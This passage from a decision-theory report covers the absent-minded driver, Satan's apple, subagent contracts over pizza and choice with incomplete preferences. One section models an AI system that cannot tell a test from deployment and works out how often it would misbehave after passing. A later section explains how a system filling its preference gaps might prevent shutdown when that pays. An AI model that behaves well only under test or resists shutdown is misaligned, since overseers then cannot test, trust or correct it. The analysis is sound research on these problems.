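- Exit now. This pays 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
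- Continue now. At the second exit this pays 1. At the first it takes him to the second, where he exits a third of the time for 4 and otherwise gets 1, an average of 2. It is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Exiting and continuing score the same under his plan, so he has no reason to depart from it. Every other plan gives him a reason to depart. Under a plan p, exiting scores 4p/(1 + p) and continuing scores (4 − 2p)/(1 + p), which are equal only at p = 2/3. If he always exited, he would rather continue, and if he always continued, he would rather exit. His baseline is therefore the full 4/3, so he gains nothing from a commitment.

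Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, consider a third kind of reasoner, which assumes, like the first driver, that a new choice applies everywhere, but scores each choice by its effect on the expected payoff from the start of the trip. This is the same calculation the driver made in the bar, so it gives 2/3 again.

| What a new choice changes | How the driver scores it | Plan that survives | Worth from the bar | Value of commitment |
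|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both exits | By where he thinks he is | 4/9 | 32/27 | 4/27 |
| This exit only | By where he thinks he is | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| Both exits | From the start of the trip | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 |

Tewolde and colleagues recommend scoring from the start for AI agents, arguing that such an agent should care about its overall performance rather than how things look from wherever it happens to be. Piccione and Rubinstein consider both assumptions about what a choice changes intuitive, but they don't think either is valid in every case. However, they call commitment to the plan made in the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

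The second row also depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. He might instead split the probability of each whole journey evenly among the exits he reaches on it. Under the 2/3 plan, he would give probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. Exiting would be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would want to continue more often. He would settle on continuing about 74 per cent of the time, and a commitment would be worth about 0.02. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that such beliefs can be exploited. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a trip has one stop or two, and at every stop someone offers him a bet that wins $1.10 if the trip has one stop and loses $1 if it has two. He accepts each time, so he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half.

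In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa tried to keep the puzzle from arising by arguing that a well-formed decision problem never includes two points on the same path that the agent cannot tell apart. One could, for example, treat the driver at each exit as a separate decision-maker who does not know which of them drives first. But this assumes that each controls only one choice, which is what the two sides disagree about.

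Commitment can still have value under that assumption. Tewolde and colleagues describe a version with three exits in which the third yields 6 and every other outcome yields 0. A driver who expects himself always to exit gains nothing by continuing once, because he would leave at the second exit for 0. Always exiting is therefore stable, but it is worth 0. Continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit is also stable and is worth 6 × 4/9 × 1/3 = 8/9. If he foresees that he will otherwise follow the first plan, he gains 8/9 by committing to the second.

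### Software in the driver's position

Computers need not forget, but Tewolde and colleagues give several reasons why an AI agent might be absent-minded. Privacy rules may forbid it to store what it learns about a person, so a driving assistant might have to judge a driver's skill without keeping a record of him. A distributed system may have to act in one place before it receives information about what it did in another. Several copies of a program may also run in the same environment without access to one another's observations.

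An AI system can face nearly the same problem as the driver when it is tested. Suppose a developer runs the system in a simulation that it cannot tell from real use, erases its memory of the test, and deploys it only if it behaved well. The system gets 0 if it misbehaves in the test, 4 if it misbehaves only after deployment, and 1 if it never misbehaves. These are the driver's payoffs, and misbehaving corresponds to exiting. The system passes the test 67 per cent of the time if it is bound to its best plan, but only 44 per cent if it reconsiders as the first driver does. The chance that it passes and then misbehaves is similar in the two cases, at 22 and 25 per cent respectively.

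Memory would help this system far more than commitment would. If it could tell the test from deployment, it would behave in the test, misbehave in deployment and get 4 every time. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen software that detected emissions tests, and conclude that a good test requires the agent to forget whether it has been tested. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) measures how much a player loses by forgetting as the ratio of its payoff with perfect recall to its payoff without it. Here that ratio is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3.

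Finding the best plan is easy with two exits but not in general. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The 2026 paper tests algorithms on 61 problems, including simulated tests and decisions under privacy limits, and a leading commercial solver finished only the tiny ones. The practical alternative is to look for a plan that no single change of choice would improve, as Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver does. Regret matching methods found such plans much faster than standard gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude, and the plans were at least as good. They may still be far from the best, as the plan of always exiting shows. A forgetful agent may therefore be unable to find a commitment that would benefit it greatly.

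### Committing to forget

An agent may also gain by binding itself to forget. Schlegel and Sun (2025) apply this idea in *Conditional Recall* to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in selling information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but once he has seen it he has no need to pay. The seller foresees this and shows him nothing. If the information is worth 10 to the buyer and the price would be 6, he misses a gain of 4 because he cannot bind himself to forget.

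The buyer could have a separate instance of a language model inspect the information, advise him whether to buy, and delete what it saw if he declines. The seller has to trust that the information will be deleted, since a program could keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun propose running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. They acknowledge that researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware, for example by observing its timing and patterns of memory access. The buyer gains because the seller responds to the commitment, as the follower does in a leadership game.

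### Satan's Apple

An agent with perfect memory can still need a commitment if it faces infinitely many choices. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden.

In Meacham's version, the first slice is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Expulsion is worth -10 to her. Satan offers the second slice 30 seconds after the first, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has made every offer within two minutes. Eve believes that taking or refusing one slice has no bearing on whether she takes the others.

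She is better off taking any given slice, whatever she does with the others. If she is going to take infinitely many others, refusing this one won't save her from expulsion. If she is going to take only finitely many, taking this one won't get her expelled. She therefore takes every slice, gets 1 for the whole apple, loses 10, and ends up with −9. She can foresee this, so −9 is her uncommitted baseline.

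| Eve binds herself to take | Her payoff | Value of the commitment before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| No slices | 0 | 9 |
| The first slice | 1/2 | 9.5 |
| The first two | 3/4 | 9.75 |
| The first ten | 1,023/1,024 | about 9.999 |
| Every slice | −9 | 0 |

If she binds herself to stop after n slices, she gets 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is at least 9 more than her baseline for any finite n. No stopping point is best, because stopping one slice later always gives her a little more. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that there is no single commitment she should make, and that decision theory can only rank the options. Meacham lets the theory permit any option whose value is close enough to the limit of 1.

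The trouble depends on there being no last slice. If there were 1,000 slices and Eve were expelled only for taking all of them, she would take 999 and refuse the last one without having to commit in advance.

### Is Eve at fault?

Arntzenius and colleagues distinguish two versions of the puzzle. If Eve picks her whole set of slices at once, she should pick a large finite set. Taking each slice is better whatever she does about the rest, but with infinitely many slices it doesn't follow that she should take them all. If she decides slice by slice, cannot bind herself, and is sure that her present choice won't affect later ones, they hold that rationality requires her to take every slice. Resolving to stop after a million does not help, because she will still have good reason to take another. They conclude that such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self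 bind".

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding on one slice solely in her interests. Advisor 37 cannot affect the others' choices, so he should recommend taking slice 37, and each of the others should recommend taking theirs. An evidential decision theorist could object that if the advisors think alike, Advisor 37's refusal is evidence that the rest will refuse too. As causal decision theorists, Arntzenius and colleagues reject this objection.

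Eve's beliefs about how one choice influences her later ones also affect what a commitment is worth. If she is confident that refusing the first slice would make her refuse all the rest, and that taking it would make her take them all, she refuses it and gets 0. A commitment is then worth less than 1 to her instead of nearly 10.

The binding also has to be extremely reliable. Suppose after binding herself she has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later slice. Over infinitely many slices, she is certain to give in infinitely often, so she is expelled. The binding would help only if the chance of failure shrank fast enough from one slice to the next, for example by halving each time.

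Some philosophers would say that Eve's series of choices is irrational even though no single choice in it is. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that a norm against such a series could not guide anyone, since people face only one decision at a time. Meacham, who rejects their defence of standard decision theory, points out that his cohesive decision theory allows but does not require Eve to stop. He notes that theories built on plans, such as those of Michael Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, require her to stop once she has planned to.

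*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* draws a different lesson. A money pump is a series of trades that each appeal to the agent but together leave it worse off. Eve is vulnerable to one although her preferences have no obvious defect, and philosophers often treat such vulnerability as proof of irrational preferences. The paper examines whether binding, or a theory of how her intentions shift as she deliberates, can solve the problem. It concludes that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

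*Paradoxes and infinity*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, questions whether such puzzles have practical implications. Nobody will make infinitely many choices in two minutes, but another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues requires only an unlimited future. A man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell, and each time he is about to leave Hell, he receives the same offer. He always accepts, so he never leaves. A program that expected to run forever would have the same problem if it always reinvested its gains because it could use them better later.

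## Two subagents who contract over a pizza

The baseline proof also assumed that the agent's preferences are complete. Kay's are incomplete, because she has a preferential gap between a beach holiday and a painting course. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent like her would gain, by its own lights, from committing itself to fill such gaps.

John Wentworth used to think that an agent could avoid exploitation without maximising a single utility function. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an eater who won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. It models him as two subagents, one that likes pepperoni and one that likes mushrooms, each of which can veto a change that makes it worse off. Nobody can drain such an agent of resources, because every trade it accepts leaves each subagent at least as well off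 as before. Wentworth thought that financial markets work in a similar way. Nobody can reliably exploit them, yet on his account they do not maximise any single utility function, because each trader can refuse a trade.

Wentworth credits Nate Soares, co-author of functional decision theory, with changing his mind. Soares (2023) recounts their exchange in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth argues there that a market can pass up sure gains even though nobody can exploit it. Suppose the market has two traders, Alice and Bob. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, so Alice refuses. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, so Bob refuses. Soares replies that sufficiently capable traders would accept both offers, leaving Alice two peppers up and Bob where he started. Alice would then give Bob a pepper,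 so each would end up one pepper better off.

Soares also describes a case in which the traders cannot pay each other. An outsider will offer, with equal probability, either a trade that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or the same trade with the roles reversed. If each vetoes the trade that costs them $1, neither gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50. The pizza contract relies on the same idea.

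### The contract

Wentworth and Lorell name their two subagents after themselves and give them these utilities:

| Subagent | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

David and John share one pizza and receive offers to swap it for another. Under the veto rule, they accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni. But John would veto swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Together, they therefore form an agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two pizzas.

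Before any offers arrive, they sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Together they now behave as if they had one complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Wentworth and Lorell do not calculate the contract's value. The figures below are this report's own, calculated from their table for a simpler game with a single offer. The pizza starts as mushroom or anchovy with equal probability. The agent is then offered anchovy in place of mushroom, or pepperoni in place of anchovy.

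With both vetoes in place, the pizza never changes. David expects half of 1 plus half of 3, which is 2, and John expects half of 2 plus half of 1, which is 1.5. With the contract, they accept either offer and get anchovy or pepperoni with equal probability, so David expects 2.5 and John expects 2. Each gains 0.5 from the contract before its cost, so by the unanimity rule the whole agent prefers to sign it.

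John and David have to sign before they know which pizza they will start with. If it is mushroom, the contract takes John from 2 to 1, and if it is anchovy, it takes David from 3 to 2. Either way, one of them will wish he had kept his veto. The contract must therefore still bind them once they know the starting pizza, just as the row player's commitment in the leadership game must still bind the row player after the column player has moved.

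### When one trade is more common than the other

If the pizza starts as mushroom only a quarter of the time, David has to give up anchovy three times as often as John has to accept it, and the full contract leaves David worse off.

| Chance of starting with mushroom | Who gives up a veto | Final pizza | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Neither | Mushroom 1/2, anchovy 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 |
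| 1/2 | Both | Anchovy 1/2, pepperoni 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1/4 | Neither | Mushroom 1/4, anchovy 3/4 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1/4 | Both | Anchovy 1/4, pepperoni 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | John always, David one time in three | Anchovy 3/4, pepperoni 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a lottery, held when David and John sign, that determines which vetoes they lose. In the last row, John always loses his veto and David loses his with probability 1/3. The probability of anchovy is still 3/4, as it was with no contract, but the remaining 1/4 is now pepperoni instead of mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom by 1, so each gains 0.25.

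Other probabilities would also work. David gains 2 and John loses 1 from swapping mushroom for anchovy, while David loses 1 and John gains 2 from swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Both gain overall as long as each swap is less than twice as likely as the other. If John always gives up his veto, David's probability of giving up his can be anything between 1/6 and 2/3. David does best near the bottom of that range and John near the top, so they still have to bargain over the terms.

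In Wentworth and Lorell's own game, the pair receive several offers, each to swap their current pizza for a random one. Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, with all five toppings equally likely each time. The table gives the chances, out of 125, of ending with each topping.

| Who gives up a veto | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David expects | John expects |
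|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 13 | 29 | 21 | 61 | 3.024 | 3.024 |
| Both | 1 | 7 | 37 | 19 | 61 | 3.056 | 3.104 |
| John always, David seven times in nine | 1 | 7 | 35 | 21 | 61 | 3.072 | 3.072 |

Both subagents gain even from the full contract here, and each gains 0.048 from the randomised one, less than 2 per cent of what he expects without a contract. They often end up with sausage whatever they sign, and they can also move directly from mushroom to pepperoni, so the vetoes seldom do much damage. Either would refuse the randomised contract if the burden of signing it exceeded 0.048.

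### From the pizza to a general claim

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences *strongly incomplete* if, for some three states, the agent prefers the second to the first but has no preference between the third and either of the others. In the pizza example, the states are mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. Kay's preferences are also strongly incomplete, and her three states are the short holiday, the long holiday and the painting course. Strong incompleteness therefore amounts to having a preferential gap.

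No utility function can represent such preferences by giving equal numbers to options between which the agent has no preference. Mushroom and pepperoni would both need the same number as anchovy, but pepperoni needs a higher number than mushroom.

The general argument for a contract takes any three such states, which can be called the worse state, the better state and the third state:

1. With some probability p, the agent commits to accept the third state in exchange for the worse one. With some probability q, it commits to accept the better state in exchange for the third.
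2. Raising p makes the third state more frequent, and raising q makes it less frequent.
3. Set both to 1. If the third state is now rarer than it was with no commitment, lower q. At q = 0 it would be more common than before, so at some value in between its frequency is unchanged. If it is more common when both are 1, lower p instead.
4. The only change left is that some probability has moved from the worse state to the better one, which is an improvement by the agent's original preferences.

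In the single-offer game with mushroom at 1/4, step 3 leaves John's probability at 1 and lowers David's to 1/3.

The argument works only if both trades have some chance of coming up. If the pizza always started as anchovy, John's promise would be worthless and David would lose by giving up his veto. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that moving probability from one state to another can affect what happens later in a long series of trades.

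They then show that preferences without strong incompleteness can be represented by a utility function. If the agent has no preference between x and y and none between y and z, it has none between x and z, because otherwise its preferences over the three would be strongly incomplete. The states therefore fall into groups, and the agent has no preference between states in the same group. By similar reasoning, if the agent prefers one member of a group to one member of another, it prefers every member of the first group to every member of the second. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

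Such an agent may still refuse to swap two options in the same group. Wentworth and Lorell treat it as a utility maximiser that needs a small incentive before it will trade. On this definition, only one subagent in the pizza example has to give up his veto. If John gives up his and David keeps his, the agent prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, so it can give those two the same utility.

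Wentworth and Lorell conclude from these two results that only utility maximisers are stable. An agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always improve its prospects by committing further, so it has a reason to continue until no strong incompleteness remains. They expect agents with incomplete preferences to tend to complete them, by contract, precommitment or self-modification.

The argument doesn't fully support the conclusion. The utility function Wentworth and Lorell construct ranks outcomes that are certain but doesn't determine how the agent compares gambles, which an expected-utility maximiser's function must do. The incentive to commit also disappears if the burden of committing outweighs the subagents' gain, as it easily could in the game with three offers. Wentworth and Lorell present the post as an intuitive statement of the idea and hope others will make it rigorous.

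Wentworth and Lorell also apply the argument to markets. A market has a representative agent when a single utility maximiser can stand in for all its traders, and most economists deny that real markets have one. If the argument is right, traders in a market without one are passing up gains, and someone who arranged the missing contracts could charge for it. But if those contracts are still missing even though people are paid to find profits, they may cost more to arrange than they are worth.

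### What the argument leaves out

Wentworth and Lorell discuss four complications of their own argument. Their random offers replace whatever pizza the pair has, so having a particular topping never makes a better offer more likely. Real trades usually specify what is given as well as what is received. If vegetarians are sure to offer a sausage pizza for a mushroom one, the mushroom pizza is worth 4 to both David and John, although eating it would be worth only 1 to David and 2 to John. They call the value of eating the pizza its terminal value, and the value of what it can lead to its instrumental value. They think the argument should use instrumental values and would then mostly still work.

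Instrumental values change, however. The value of the mushroom pizza falls back towards 1 for David and 2 for John as time runs out for finding a vegetarian, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. A contract that permanently fixed one ranking of toppings could therefore commit them to bad trades. Wentworth and Lorell suggest committing instead to a policy that specifies what to do at each time and after each piece of news.

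The subagents also look ahead inconsistently, since they consider every trade they might face when they sign the contract, but compare the pizza on offer only with the one they have when they trade. Suppose they have mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy for it, and then pepperoni for the anchovy. Under the veto rule, John blocks the first trade and they keep the mushroom, although both would be better off with pepperoni. With the contract, they get the pepperoni. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies that an agent that plans ahead can avoid such dominated outcomes without completing its preferences.

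Wentworth and Lorell say that this mixture of myopia and foresight is realistic in some settings. Evolution, a designer or a neural network's training process might shape the preferences of a myopic agent in advance. In that case, the agent doesn't commit itself. The designer may have a reason to complete the agent's preferences, but that doesn't show that the agent would choose to complete them.

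David and John may also disagree about which offers are likely. In the single-offer game, suppose David thinks the pizza will start as mushroom a quarter of the time, while John thinks it will do so three quarters of the time. Each then expects to be the one who usually gives something up, and to lose 0.25 from the full contract. Randomising doesn't help, because David expects to gain only if his probability of giving up his veto is less than two thirds of John's, while John expects to gain only if David's probability is more than one and a half times John's. If their estimates were swapped, both would expect to gain a lot. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people with different beliefs can also make bets or insure each other, which might make up for the expected losses, but they do not work out how.

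### Why the argument matters for shutdown

Wentworth and Lorell wrote the post after reading Elliott Thornley's entry in the AI Alignment Awards contest. Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to keep an AI system from interfering with a shutdown button. If the system has a preferential gap between being shut down and continuing, it has less reason to spend resources influencing the button. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that designers cannot rely on this unless they find a way around their argument, since the system would have a reason to fill in the gaps.

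In the pizza contract, let mushroom stand for continuing with a small profit, pepperoni for continuing with a large one, and anchovy for being shut down. A system that followed the randomised contract would let itself be shut down in some cases where it expected a small profit, and prevent shutdown in equally many cases where it could make a large one. The overall chance of shutdown would stay the same, but people would lose control over when it happened. A comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Wentworth's follow-up from October 2023, points out that people want a shutdown button so that they can decide when to use it.

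In the same discussion, a participant defending the follow-up is "reasonably optimistic" that designers can overcome the problem, but says that replacing the veto rule with a better one would not be enough by itself, because designers would still have to show that the system's actual behaviour keeps the gaps.

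## A single agent that plans despite gaps in its preferences

The pizza contract helps David and John because they would otherwise veto trades that together benefit them both. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Elliott Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, which he called a myopic veto rule. An agent that follows this rule judges each trade without considering what it could lead to. A single agent with the same preferences could look ahead instead, and might then get the same benefit without a contract.

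### Two money pumps

Kay prefers seven days at the beach to six, and has no preference between either holiday and her painting course. With these preferences, she can end up with a worse version of what she started with in one short decision tree, the single-souring money pump, and miss a better version in another, the single-sweetening money pump.

| Money pump | First choice | Second choice, if she swaps | How she does worse than she could have |
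|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | Keep the seven-day holiday, or swap it for the course | Keep the course, or swap it for the six-day holiday | She swaps twice and gets six days instead of seven |
| Single-sweetening | Keep the six-day holiday, or swap it for the course | Keep the course, or swap it for the seven-day holiday | She refuses the first swap and gets six days instead of seven |

Under the veto rule, Kay refuses the first swap in both trees. That protects her in the single-souring tree, but in the single-sweetening one she misses out on a day at the beach. Like Kay, people often stick with what they already have. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, uses incomplete preferences to explain this and other well-known habits.

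Kay's preferences permit these losses, but she could avoid the loss in either tree without choosing against a preference. In a forcing money pump, by contrast, the agent strictly prefers to make every trade. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the same drink and less money. Kay's preferences contain no such cycle.

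Gaps in an agent's preferences can still permit large losses. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe an agent that swaps A for B, pays ten cents to improve B to B+, swaps B+ for A, and starts again. Its preferences require only the ten-cent trade and permit the other two, but it loses ten cents every time it makes all three.

If Kay expects to swap twice in the single-souring tree, she expects to end up with the six-day holiday unless she binds herself, so she would strictly prefer to bind herself to keep the seven-day one. If she could swap twice but knows that she won't, she gains nothing from binding herself.

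Thornley argues that an agent that sees both trades coming can compare whole sequences of trades. In the single-sweetening tree, swapping twice is better than refusing, so Kay should make the first swap. If she doesn't see the second trade coming, she may miss the extra day, but she has no reason to bind herself because she doesn't know she could get it.

Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that it can then treat the later trade as a lottery. Suppose Kay thinks that if she swaps the six-day holiday for the course, she has an even chance of later being offered seven days, which she plans to accept. On the scale that tracks time with her children, the swap scores 4.5 (half of 7 plus half of 2), against 6 for keeping the holiday. On the painting scale, it also scores 4.5 (half of 1 plus half of 8), against 1. She has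 no preference between swapping and keeping, so she would not strictly prefer to commit to the swap. If the chance of the second offer is 80 per cent or more, the swap is at least as good on both scales and better on one, so she should make it, again without any commitment device.

### Petersen's rule

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns this kind of foresight into a general rule, which Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the available plans it now finds acceptable. It may pick any of these plans that none of the others strictly dominated at an earlier point.

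In the single-sweetening tree, Kay has three plans:

1. Keep the six-day holiday. She strictly prefers the seven-day holiday, which two swaps would bring her, so this plan is out.
2. Swap once and keep the course. She prefers neither holiday to the course, so this plan is acceptable.
3. Swap twice and take the seven-day holiday. This is acceptable too.

She therefore makes the first swap. At the second choice she may keep the course or take the seven-day holiday, since neither plan dominated the other earlier. Committing to the seven-day holiday would not get her an outcome she strictly prefers, whichever she would otherwise have picked.

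The backward-looking part of the rule matters in the single-souring tree. Once Kay has swapped the seven-day holiday for the course, she has no preference between the course and the six-day holiday. But at the first choice she strictly preferred the seven-day holiday to the six-day one, so the rule excludes the six-day holiday and she keeps the course.

The rule builds on one that Richard Bradley (2015) called Strong Maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then eliminates any option that it considers exactly as good as one it has eliminated. Suppose Kay prefers seven days at one resort to six days there, and is indifferent between six days there and six days at a second resort. She has never compared seven days at the first resort with six days at the second. She doesn't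 prefer either of the other options to six days at the second resort, but Strong Maximality still eliminates it because she considers it exactly as good as six days at the first, which she has already eliminated.

This works even for an agent whose preferences are not transitive. Bradley requires only Suzumura consistency, which rules out any circle of options in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them to the next. He shows that the rule always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if its preferences meet this condition.

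### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also never makes losing choices that its preferences allow but don't require. His results cover agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences in finite decision trees.

| How the agent chooses | With no chance events | With chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Myopically, by Strong Maximality | It is unexploitable, but may not be opportunistic | No result |
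| Naively, by Dynamic Strong Maximality | It ends up only with options that nothing else in the tree beats | Its present and later verdicts on plans agree, if the chance of an event does not depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticatedly, by Dynamic Strong Maximality | The same as for the naive agent | It carries out only the best feasible plans, even without that condition |
| Resolutely | It follows a plan that was acceptable at the start | The same |

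If a plan is acceptable at the start, what remains of it stays acceptable as the agent carries it out. Conversely, if the agent later finds a way of continuing acceptable, it would have found it acceptable earlier too. For trees with chance events, Petersen assumes that the agent's probabilities are precise and its preferences stay the same.

The condition on chance events fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the probability of seeing the million depends on what the agent would do if it saw it. The result for sophisticated choice also covers such cases, but only for feasible plans, meaning those the agent would carry out. An agent that would take both boxes if it saw the money could still gain from a commitment that made taking only one box feasible.

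When the agent has no preference between two branches, working backwards does not determine which one it will take, so sophisticated choice needs an extra step. Petersen adopts a procedure from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz in which the agent splits the problem into versions, each assuming a particular pick at that point, solves each one, and chooses among the solutions. Ordinary Strong Maximality can still fail here because it compares options locally. The six-day holiday remains permissible when compared with the course, even though the agent prefers the seven-day holiday elsewhere in the tree to the six-day one but not to the course.

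For resolute choice, Petersen gives no formal proof, because a resolute agent sticks to its initial plan by definition.

Petersen has since developed this work in *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper characterises the most permissive preference-based choice rule of its kind for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive. The abstract also notes that incomplete preferences can conflict with consistency over time even when they never change.

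### Should Kay's past choices matter?

Dynamic Strong Maximality would allow Kay to swap the course for the six-day holiday if the course had been a present, but not if she had given up the seven-day holiday to get it, even though her options and preferences are the same in both cases.

Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* discusses this difficulty with a puzzle from Brian Hedden. On Monday you put $50 in one of two boxes, one with tickets for a safari and the other with tickets for a scuba holiday. On Tuesday you choose a box. You have no preference between the holidays, even if one comes with $50. So if you put the money with the safari tickets, you seem free to take the scuba tickets on Tuesday, although you could have had the scuba holiday and the $50.

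Three plausible claims conflict here:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- An option is permissible if the agent strictly prefers nothing else on offer.
- It is irrational to take the box without the money.

Bradley gives up the claim about permissible options. So does Petersen, whose rule excludes the scuba tickets on Tuesday because a better version was available on Monday. Adam Elga has objected to theories that appeal to plans in this way. He thinks that if an agent's current preferences and options are the same, its past should not affect what it is rational to choose. Hedden himself seems to accept that taking the box without the money is rational.

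If Hedden is right, being rational is not enough to prevent this loss, so a commitment may be more valuable. Suppose the agent puts the money with the safari tickets and expects to pick a box at random on Tuesday. It then has an even chance of getting the safari with $50 or the scuba holiday without it. If it instead tosses a coin on Monday, puts the money in the box the coin selects, and binds itself to take that box, it has the same chance of each holiday and always gets the $50.

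An agent that follows Petersen's rule doesn't need to bind itself in this way. Following the rule is also less demanding than the resolve required of Kavka's toxin drinker, who must carry out a plan he would prefer to abandon. Petersen's agent follows its earlier comparisons only where its present preferences leave the choice open.

### The pizza game with a single agent

The single-offer pizza game tests whether this is enough when chance is involved. Suppose one agent scores each pizza on both David's scale and John's, and compares plans by applying the unanimity rule to their expected values. As before, the pizza starts as mushroom or anchovy with equal probability, and the agent can then swap mushroom for anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni. Neither Petersen nor Wentworth and Lorell apply Dynamic Strong Maximality to this game, but the values of the four plans can be calculated from the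 utilities in the contract.

| Plan | Final pizza | David's scale | John's scale | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | Mushroom 1/2, anchovy 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes, by accepting both |
| Accept both trades | Anchovy 1/2, pepperoni 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 | No |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy | 3 | 1 | No |
| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom 1/2, pepperoni 1/2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | No |

Without a contract, David and John refuse both trades. A single agent that compares whole plans at the start will not do this. If it carries out any of the other three plans, no commitment would make it strictly better off. For example, suppose it expects to accept only the anchovy trade. Committing to accept both trades would gain it 1 on John's scale but lose it 0.5 on David's, so it has no preference about whether to make that commitment.

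Suppose the agent waits to see which pizza it has and then tosses a coin to decide whether to trade, since it has no preference either way. It ends up with mushroom a quarter of the time, anchovy half the time and pepperoni a quarter of the time, which is worth 2.25 on David's scale and 1.75 on John's. Committing to accept both trades would leave the chance of anchovy at one half, raise the chance of pepperoni from a quarter to one half and reduce the chance of mushroom to zero. This would be worth 0.25 more on each scale, so the agent strictly prefers to commit.

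The coin need not be fair. Unless the agent is certain to accept at least one of the trades when it is offered, it would raise its expected value on both scales by committing to accept each a little more often.

Drawing one plan at random at the start also leaves the agent worse off than it could be. If the agent gives each undominated plan a one-third chance, its expected values before the draw are 2.33 and 1.83, so committing to accept both trades would gain it 0.17 on each scale. After the draw, no commitment would make it strictly better off. The agent avoids this loss if it chooses a plan without randomizing.

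### Do Petersen's results rule out picking branch by branch?

Whether the coin-tossing agent breaks Petersen's rule depends on how it carries its plan from one choice to the next. Under his result for naive choice, what remains of an acceptable plan stays acceptable. If the pizza starts as mushroom, keeping it is still acceptable because that is part of the plan to accept only pepperoni. The same holds if the pizza starts as anchovy, since keeping it is part of the plan to accept only anchovy.

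A naive agent that chooses afresh may therefore be disposed to keep whichever pizza it gets. Each of these choices belongs to an acceptable plan, and the agent makes only one of them in any single game, so its behavior in that game is consistent with the rule. But its two dispositions together form the dominated plan of refusing both trades. The agreement between earlier and later verdicts does not rule this out, because it applies to each branch separately.

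Petersen's agent is supposed to select a plan that covers every contingency. If it also sticks to that plan, it never tosses a coin at the later choice, so the problem doesn't arise. The sophisticated version also avoids the problem, as long as the agent follows its chosen solution in each branch. It would compare the four combinations of picks at the start and discard the one in which it refuses both trades.

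Petersen's results support the claim that an agent with incomplete preferences gains nothing from binding itself in this game if it picks one undominated plan and keeps to it. They do not establish this for an agent that follows the naive version of the rule but forgets which plan it adopted. Such an agent would gain from a binding device, though a note of its plan would work as well if the agent followed the note whenever it had no preference between its options.

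### Is refusing both trades really worse?

The argument so far assumes that the agent strictly prefers accepting both trades to refusing both. Some philosophers would deny this, because the pizza game has the same structure as Caspar Hare's opaque sweetening puzzle.

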